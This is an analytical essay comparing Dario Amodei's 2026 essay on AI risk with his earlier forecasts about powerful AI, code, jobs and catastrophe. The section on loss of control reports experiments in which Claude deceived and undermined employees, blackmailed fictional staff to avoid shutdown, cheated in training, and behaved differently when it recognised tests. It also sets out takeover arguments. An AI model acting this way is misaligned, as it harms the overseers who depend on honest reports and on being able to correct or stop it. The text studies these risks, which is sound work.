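# Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) compared with his earlier forecasts

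## The essay and the earlier statements it builds on

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. He has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and used to run research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. Fortune reported in *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that he left OpenAI because he wanted to build a model that people could trust more.

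On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal website. The essay is about the danger of AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything, and it runs to 20,000 words by the count in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The title comes from a scene in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation, and she chooses how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity has now reached that stage and that going through it is inevitable. He considers the outcome uncertain but calls the odds good if people act "decisively and carefully".

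To sort the dangers he uses a thought experiment. Suppose that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each of them is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and the country can take ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? Amodei gives five answers and a chapter to each:

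1. Autonomy risks: the country might have aims of its own that are hostile to humans, and the strength to impose them.
2. Misuse for destruction: if the geniuses simply follow instructions, a terrorist could hire some of them and do far more damage than before.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company that controls the country could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: even a peaceful country of this kind could cause mass unemployment or pile up wealth in very few hands.
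5. Indirect effects: the rush of new science and technology could destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

Amodei opens several chapters by setting aside risks he has already discussed. In the chapter on destruction, he supposes that AI's own aims are no longer a threat. He sets aside all security threats in the economic chapter, and in the last chapter he supposes that people have dealt with all the other risks. A reader who finds the idea of AI rebellion absurd would therefore still have to answer most of the essay's arguments.

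The 50 million is a supposition, but it has not always been reported as one. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026), a news report in Fortune, every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners", though Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps the word "imagine" in the body of the article. Amodei also did not work the numbers out with much care. He says in a single sentence that AI operates hundreds of times faster than people and that, as a result, the country can take only ten actions to their one.

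Autonomy risks depend on misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei traces the problem to how developers make these systems. They choose an architecture, data and a training method, and training then sets billions of numbers that no human wrote. He compares this to growing a plant, in which the gardener picks the species and sets up the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Developers therefore struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tried. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the AI does what somebody asks and the fault lies with that person.

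### What counts as powerful AI

The imaginary country stands for a kind of system that Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He expects it to resemble today's large language models in form, but he leaves room for a different design or for several models working together. What matters is that it has all of these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
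- It has every means of working that a person at a computer has, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
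- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, and it absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it back.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

"Country of geniuses in a datacenter" is his summary of the whole list.

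Amodei copied this definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), changing only the punctuation. He kept the parenthesis that ties the millions of copies to the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Because both essays use the same definition, any difference between their dates for powerful AI reflects a change in his forecast.

His other statements are less consistent. Anthropic (2025), a submission to the White House, lists only four properties, leaving out the copies and the speed. It sets the threshold at abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei's own text requires the system to be smarter than they are. The threshold was lower still in an interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), where it was "a generally well-educated human". A machine could reach that level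 well before it outdid Nobel laureates in most fields, so the dates he forecast that year are only loosely comparable with the later ones.

### Why he expects it at all

Amodei's case rests on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as their developers add computing power and training material. He was among the first to document the pattern, at OpenAI in 2018. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave United States senators a rough formula for the combined input behind this improvement, multiplying the number of chips used to train a system by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply that the combined input was growing between about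 sixfold (2 × 1.4 × 2) and twentyfold (5 × 2 × 2) a year.

That growth is in inputs, and a system with twenty times the input is not twenty times as capable. Each multiplication of the input has brought a fairly steady gain in measured performance, and these gains had continued for about a decade when Amodei wrote in 2026. Three years earlier, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic; by January 2026 it was making progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Amodei argues that if the curve continues, AI will surpass human ability at essentially everything before long, though he grants that this continuation is not certain. The argument has a further gap that he does not dwell on. Past gains in measured performance are mainly evidence about skills that can be measured, and weeks of unsupervised work, which his definition requires, are much harder to test than arithmetic.

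He then adds a second mechanism, which others call recursive self-improvement. AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which helps engineers build the next model sooner, and the next model writes better code. Amodei reports seeing the early part of this loop from inside the company, and he forecasts that one generation of AI will eventually build its successor with little or no human help. He also thinks the loop would make the race between countries more dangerous, because whoever entered it first might pull away from everyone else.

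### The optimistic essay and the rest of the record

Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 to describe what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right. He covered five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. After one sentence on when powerful AI might come, he asked readers to assume that it would come reasonably soon and to think about the five to ten years after that. He remarked that the timing could fill a separate essay, which he would probably write at some point. In 2026 he again wrote that the question deserved its own essay and again dealt with it briefly, so neither the 2024 essay nor the 2026 one contains a full argument for its dates.

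UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* described the newer essay as a pivot to a more urgent and sober analysis. That is a fair description of the subject matter, but the shift doesn't show that Amodei changed his mind. He began the 2024 essay by explaining that he thinks and talks about risks a great deal and would probably continue to. He argued that market forces would deliver most of the benefits whatever he said, whereas people's actions could still affect the risks, and that an AI company that dwells on the wonders of AI sounds like a propagandist. Fifteen months earlier, he had devoted most of his Senate testimony to danger, above all to biological weapons. The 2024 essay has no section on biological weapons, but that doesn't mean he had stopped worrying about them.

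Differences in wording between the 2024 and 2026 essays are evidence about Amodei's views only where both essays address the same claim, which they do in several places. In 2024 he had already written that AI seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, and that he saw no strong reason to think it would inherently favour democracy. He also expected that in the long run AI would become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would stop making sense.

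The two essays belong to a longer series of public statements:

- 25 July 2023: written testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, for the hearing whose official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).
- August 2023: podcast interviews of that year, among them a two-hour conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, released on the 8th.
- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*.
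- 6 March 2025: Anthropic's submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan.
- April 2025: *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a plea for research into the inner workings of AI models before they become too powerful.
- 28 May 2025: a warning about jobs, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

These statements deserve different weight. The essays and the testimony are in Amodei's own words, so their word choice can be examined closely. The submission states a company's position. The Axios reporters paraphrased his central warning about jobs, so the exact verb is theirs.

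### Kept, sharpened or softened

Amodei has kept a forecast if its date, probability word, scope and stated conditions are all unchanged. He has sharpened it if the date is earlier, the probability word is stronger, the scope is wider or a condition has been dropped, and softened it if any of these has changed in the opposite direction. Some forecasts have been sharpened in one respect and softened in another, and a single label for those would be misleading.

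Forecasts have to be converted to calendar dates before they can be compared. A forecast of "two years away" made in 2024 and repeated in 2026 has slipped by two years. Small shifts also mean little. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei judged that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is as large as the whole interval when a forecast looks only one or two years ahead.

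Anthropic stated its forecast more strongly in its publicity than in the policy submission being publicized. In the submission, from March 2025, the company wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the web announcement, it wrote "we expect" and gave late 2026 or early 2027, citing *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". "Could" with "as early as" gives the earliest plausible date, while "expect" gives the likely one. Anthropic also wrote in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", whose term runs to January 2029. This is compatible with the more cautious sentence because the more certain wording covers a longer period, which is why the wording and date of each forecast need to be read together.

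Amodei writes of half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, covering his remarks at Davos that January, reported the figure as half of all white-collar jobs, a much larger claim. The benefits described in the 2024 essay are all conditional on things going right, so a 2026 warning about how they might go wrong doesn't contradict them.

Near the start of the 2026 essay, Amodei writes, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." Taken literally, this disclaimer would make it pointless to compare the essay with his earlier forecasts. But a few paragraphs later he gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years, which is a statement of likelihood. The disclaimer fits his discussion of the dangers better than his predictions about timing. It follows a remark that his concerns could prove moot, and he mostly argues that the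 dangers could happen and would be terrible, without giving odds. Still, he goes straight on to say that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, so he seems to have meant the disclaimer to cover the pace of progress too. His specific phrases are the better guide to what he believes, though the disclaimer is a reminder that he holds those views loosely.

He qualifies that remark about the pace of AI in a footnote, where he writes that he has become surer over the years of the course AI is on and of its probably overtaking people in every field, though some uncertainty remains. He gives no figure or starting point for this change, and he makes no similar statement about the five dangers.

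## Dates for powerful AI, AI-written code and lost jobs

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year between his two essays. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and he presented this as something he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay gave 2026 as the earliest possible date. The two wordings meant much the same thing in October 2024, when 2026 was one to two years off. By January 2026, "1–2 years" meant January 2027 to January 2028, so the earliest date had moved from the start of 2026 to the start of 2027 in fifteen months.

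In its March 2025 web announcement, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The date in "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2027, falls within that range, but Amodei was less confident about it. He wrote that powerful AI "could" arrive then and might be considerably further out. He gave it a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few.

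The 2026 essay roughly keeps the forecast Amodei gave in person at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 and softens the one on his company's website from the same month. At the Council, he forecast with 70 or 80 percent confidence that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in another two, three or maybe four years. Four years from March 2025 ends in March 2029. The essay's "next few years", counted from January 2026, ends at about the same time if "few" means three.

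In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, soon after the essay came out, Patel asked Amodei why he thought powerful AI was one year away rather than ten. Amodei began with a weaker claim, a 90% chance within ten years. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The 90% figure doesn't support the one-year forecast, since someone who expected powerful AI in 2034 could also give it.

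In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", so his forecast window had again shifted later as time passed.

| Statement | Dates it implies | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
| Anthropic's announcement, March 2025 | late 2026 or early 2027 | "expect" |
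| Public interview, March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70 or 80 percent |
| Essay, January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | "decent chance" |
| Essay, January 2026 | the next few years | "very strong chance" |
| Podcast interview, early 2026 | within ten years | 90% |
| Essay, June 2026 | June 2027 to June 2028 | "likely", if scaling continues |

The essay hedges its forecast with "could" and "decent chance", which makes it less definite than the announcement of March 2025. Kahn dropped these hedges in Fortune, writing that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". He thought this was perhaps Amodei's most explicit prediction yet, as it does seem to be without the hedges. Semafor kept the "could". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same word in his post *On The Adolescence of Technology* and concluded that Amodei had not fully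 doubled down. He worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere that month, and that people would accuse him of a stupid prediction if 2027 ended without powerful AI. Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI by then at less than 10%.

### The case for speed, and a test of it

Amodei bases these dates on the smooth improvement from scaling and on the help that AI gives to AI research. He relies more on the second argument in 2026 than he did in 2024. In a footnote to the earlier essay, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In January 2026, he argued that this feedback loop means the smooth curve probably understates the coming progress, and that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor alone. The two essays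 don't flatly contradict each other, because the footnote was about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

He offered only one measurement, a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

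Ryan Greenblatt had already used time horizons to argue against Anthropic's dates, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He assumed that the company gave early 2027 about a 50% chance, and he turned Amodei's description of powerful AI into three abilities that people could check:

- It can do all or nearly all AI research and development, at least as fast as human researchers would.
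- In most scientific fields, it can take over nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI systems clearly have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed. Greenblatt put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, although he thought powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

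Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what 2026 would have to look like. He took the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

- March 2026: AI completes most tasks that take an engineer at an AI company a day, and research engineers are 1.8 times as productive.
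- June 2026: AI completes most two-week tasks, and the engineers are almost three times as productive.
- September 2026: AI completes most tasks of many months, and the figure is about five.
- December 2026: AI does virtually all research engineering.
- February 2027: AI does virtually all AI research, and powerful AI follows a month later.

The trend in METR's data was much slower. It implied a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and three hours at 80%. Greenblatt guessed that the 50% horizon would be about half as long on real engineering tasks inside an AI company, or eight hours, which is one working day. He therefore expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 on the fast timeline.

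Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Going from four hours to 500 takes seven doublings, or three and a half years at two doublings a year, while reaching 16 hours takes only two doublings. Amodei's feedback loop would have to close most of this gap. Greenblatt doubted that it could do so in time, because engineering is only one input to AI progress. He thought making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only about 70%. He also thought that one to four years might pass between the full automation of engineering and powerful AI, whereas Amodei gives the same estimate of one to two years for both the self-building loop and powerful AI.

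The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously was that the trend may be a poor guide because it rests on a short history. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do software engineering on its own. He still thought that even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not.

By December 2026 AI has met one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In January he wrote only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems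 in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

Results on everyday research work are weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields should have passed at least some of them. The contrast with mathematics fits the doubt Amodei raised with Patel, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a researcher has noticed what matters.

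In software, models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is at or somewhat above the level Greenblatt expected, but well short of the full automation of research engineering that would be needed by now for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. Strictly speaking, none of Amodei's dates has been proven wrong yet, because the date he gave in 2024 was only the earliest possible one and the window he gave in January 2026 opens next month.

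### AI that writes 90% of the code

The deadline for Amodei's forecast about AI-written code has passed. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not limit either claim to Anthropic.

In early 2026, Amodei qualified the forecast, telling Patel that it had come true "at least at some places" and naming Anthropic and many users of its models. Kahn agreed about Anthropic, citing the company's statement that Claude had written almost all of its Claude Cowork tool, but put the share at most other businesses at 20% to 40%. Kahn also gave the forecast's window as six to nine months, which is longer than it was. Even for Anthropic, the timing is doubtful. In November 2025, after the window had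 closed, Greenblatt believed that AI was probably writing a majority of the company's committed code but that the 90% forecast had not come true. The forecast was wrong as a general claim. For Anthropic it was roughly right, but it probably came true late. In June 2026, three months after the date by which Amodei had forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code, he wrote only that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies".

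The share of code is in any case a poor measure of how much engineering AI does. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the lines of software in one sense. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of their code. In the January essay Amodei distinguished writing all the code from doing an engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing computers in the cloud and improving products. He set out the steps in between for Patel:

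1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. It writes all of them.
3. It does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish.
4. It does all of today's tasks, while engineers move on to managing and other higher-level work.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei also expects the fifth step to happen, but complained that people had mistaken his forecast of the first step for a forecast of the fifth. He predicted that AI would be able to handle coding from start to finish in one or two years, which would be between early 2027 and early 2028.

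### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's May 2025 warning about jobs covers a wider range of dates. He restated it in January 2026, writing that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in the next one to five years. He did not say whether the years still ran from 2025. The range is May 2026 to May 2030 if counted from the original warning, or January 2027 to January 2031 if counted from the essay.

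Amodei's wording also varies. He writes that AI could "displace" the jobs and, a few pages later, that it will "disrupt" them, while Kahn's article uses "eliminated". A worker may keep a disrupted job even if most of the work changes, so the forecast is alarming mainly if it means that workers lose their jobs.

Amodei expects AI able to do nearly any job within one to two years, but allows up to five for half of the most junior office jobs to be lost. He attributes the gap to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms after it becomes available. Even Claude Code, a programming tool that a single developer can start using at once, reaches large companies many months after start-ups, because lawyers have to approve it and someone has to set it up for all the staff. Amodei still expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown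 from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. He thinks start-ups with few employees may replace old firms that adopt AI too slowly.

Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion for what AI still can't do. Firms hire people all the time, he argued, and AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Amodei answered that permissions, old software and changes in management cause real delays however capable the model is. Adoption would be slow at first under either explanation, so slow adoption alone can't show who is right.

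Amodei's main argument about jobs is that AI will not follow the pattern of earlier automation. When machines took over 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the other 10%. When machines took over almost everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. He gives four reasons to bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat:

- Speed: in two years, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Workers and labour markets adjust much more slowly.
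- Breadth: entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so someone who loses one of them would normally try another. AI threatens all of them at once, along with the new jobs that would otherwise appear.
- Level of ability: AI seems to climb from weaker to stronger performance in each field. It may therefore hit people of lower intellectual ability first, whatever their occupation, and retraining would not help them much.
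- Gap-filling: people usually keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly. AI companies look for those parts and train the next model on them.

Amodei admits that speed alone would only make the transition painful. AI's breadth and its ability to fill gaps matter more for lasting unemployment, because they remove the work that displaced people would move to. In June 2026 he described "significant enduring job loss" as a "decent possibility", without giving a percentage or a date.

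The employment studies of 2026 found some effect on young workers, but nothing close to the loss of half their jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes. These results don't refute Amodei, because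 his window has at least three years left, but most of the displacement he forecast would still have to come.

### Comparative advantage and growth

Amodei did change his emphasis on how comparative advantage would affect jobs. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. In 2024 Amodei agreed that this would keep people employed in the short term and make them more productive. He argued that if AI did 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to occupy almost everyone. He thought the human economy might continue to make sense even a little after powerful AI arrived. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 he still called comparative advantage "a very powerful tool", though he expected AI to take over the remaining human tasks eventually.

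In January 2026 he used the same 90% and 10% to describe farming, and bet that AI would be different. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he argued, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile. An AI a thousand times as productive as a person does an hour of that person's work in under four seconds, less time than it takes to explain the task. People might still find work, but at very low wages. Amodei's long-run view of the economy is the same in both essays, but he dropped the short-run reassurance and now expects a short-term shock of unprecedented size.

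Amodei's growth forecast became broader, although he presented it as unchanged. In 2026 he wrote that he had suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, and he didn't name a region. The 20% in that 2024 essay applied only to the developing world. He called it "a dream scenario", with half the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Poor countries can grow unusually fast by adopting what rich ones already have, and several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Rich countries can't catch up in this way, so the same rate there is a much bolder claim. Amodei has made a version of that claim elsewhere. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites him for growth of 10–15% a year in a discussion of advanced economies. In March 2025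 he had raised 10% growth in the United States only as a hypothetical, and warned his audience that it would sound like "crazy town".

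## Loss of control, weapons and the seizure of power

Amodei gives few dates and no percentages for the dangers in his January 2026 essay, which makes these warnings harder to test than his forecasts about code or jobs. He begins with loss of control, which he calls autonomy risks. He thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. It would have no bodies, but it could operate self-driving cars and other robots, design better ones, or pay people to act for it. Most of his argument is therefore about whether an AI would choose to take over.

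Amodei rejects two confident answers to the question of whether people could lose control of AI. The first is that they couldn't, because developers train AI to do what people ask. Amodei understands the AI researcher Yann LeCun to hold this view, on which AI would no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner would, because nothing would give it the impulse. Amodei replies that AI systems already do things nobody asked for, including deception, blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. He made a related argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, saying that a model learns facts by predicting what comes next, and that nothing in this process determines what it should value. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 he called the models "very unpredictable".

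Amodei disputes the opposite answer, that disaster is inevitable. Its proponents argue that developers train AI on many kinds of tasks and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The AI therefore learns that power is generally useful, applies that lesson to the real world and takes control at humanity's expense. Amodei objects that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his account, a model first learns from human writing, where it picks up a wide range of humanlike "personas". Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power would help.

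His own position lies between the two:

1. Training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviours.
2. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as AI learns to handle longer tasks.
3. Some will be destructive, at first to individuals and later perhaps to humanity as a whole.
4. An intelligent system that acts on its own, holds to a destructive course and is hard to control could therefore cause an existential disaster, even if nobody can say beforehand how it would start.

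Amodei gives examples of how a loss of control might start. An AI trained on many stories about machines rebelling could come to expect that it will rebel too. It could decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players.

These steps show that a disaster is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on how many behaviours are both persistent and destructive. Mowshowitz called the conclusion extremely modest and obvious. He thinks AI will get out of control by default and that only wise action can prevent it, whereas Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that something will go wrong by default.

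The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by inviting Claude to cheat and explaining that this would help researchers understand the training environments.

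Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. The use of real environments makes that experiment the most persuasive of the three. It also shows that a trap can be easy to remove once found, so his argument depends on the traps that people miss.

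Testing before release may not catch these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in some tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal state to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. Amodei also doubts that well-behaved AIs would keep the others in check, because companies use similar training methods, which could all fail in the same way.

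### The percentages he left out

Amodei's first well-documented estimate of the chance of catastrophe comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), an interview released on 6 October. As quoted in both Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) and NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), he put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He gave a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. NewsBusters restated this as a one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity, which takes the top of his range and replaces catastrophe with extinction.

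On 17 September 2025, at a summit in Washington, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The 25% figure is at the top of his earlier range, but the outcome it refers to is vaguer. The two chances add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so they are probably not careful estimates.

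Axios was still citing both numbers in September 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave the range, and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the 25% next to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction. Amodei's and Hinton's estimates measure different things, because a dictatorship or a plague that most people survived would count as going really badly but not as extinction. Amodei's wording also doesn't limit his figures to loss of control.

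The January essay has no such figure. Amodei writes that he disagrees with the notion of misalignment being "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", that it has "a measurable probability", and that humanity's odds are good if people act well. All of this is compatible with 25%, since a one-in-four risk is not "probable" in the ordinary sense and many people would call three-to-one odds good. Leaving out the number softens the presentation, but it isn't evidence that he lowered his estimate. The omission could still have a large effect on readers, because someone who knows only the essay can't tell whether he means 1% or 25%. Mowshowitz similarly complained that writing "autonomy" where others would write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies" made the warning easier to ignore for people who would rather not listen.

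### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Amodei's harshest criticism in the essay is of people more worried about AI than he is. He urges readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk. He criticizes the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 for using the language of religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a political backlash certain.

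Others had long used the word about him. A New York Times headline placed Anthropic at the "White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism" (Roose, 2023, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*). Amodei denied being a "doomer" in his 2024 essay, and in July 2025 the host of Big Technology Podcast introduced him as a guest who had come to fire back at people who called him one (*AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, 2025). Amodei also complained about religious language in the 2024 essay, but there he was criticizing public figures, including AI company leaders, who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

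Mowshowitz called "doomerism" a slur and blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic and political interests. He granted that some campaigners had overreached, and considered the open letter calling for a pause in AI development a mistake. He objected mainly to Amodei's account of the pessimists' reasoning, which Amodei says implicitly assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI takeover, called this description a common misconception and quoted its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in reply.

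Yudkowsky said that the well-known thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips uses one goal because one goal is easier to explain. An AI that values each paperclip at 2 points, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000 would still score higher with more factories, energy and freedom from interference, and so would an AI with a hundred goals. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, added that Amodei never said whose argument he was describing, which made the description hard to contest. Stewart also thought Amodei had reversed the burden of proof by asking critics to prove that AI will destroy the world, when developers ought to show that it won't.

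The charge of misrepresentation is partly fair. Amodei didn't reduce the whole pessimistic argument to a single-goal machine, since his summary of it starts from an AI trained on "a wide variety of goals". He did say that the argument has a hidden assumption of a single goal, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that it doesn't need one. But in the same sentence Amodei attributed a second assumption to the pessimists, that the AI pursues its goal in a clean, consequentialist manner, choosing whatever action best serves the result. The arithmetic doesn't address this assumption, since an AI with a hundred goals and a humanlike character might still not choose its actions by adding up points.

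Mowshowitz did respond to this argument. He argued that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also find reasons to gain power, and that current models have humanlike complexity because it helps them cope with their limitations, so a sufficiently advanced AI would outgrow it. This is the real disagreement between the two sides. Neither can refute the other for now, because Amodei's evidence about personas comes from current models and Mowshowitz's prediction is about future ones.

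### Biological weapons

Amodei gave a date to the danger of biological weapons before he gave one to loss of control. In July 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported his warning about loss of control, with the risks of AI sorted into short, medium and long term. Two weeks later, in his Senate testimony, he put biological weapons in the medium term. He told the senators that AI could already supply some of the specialised knowledge involved, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026) it would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

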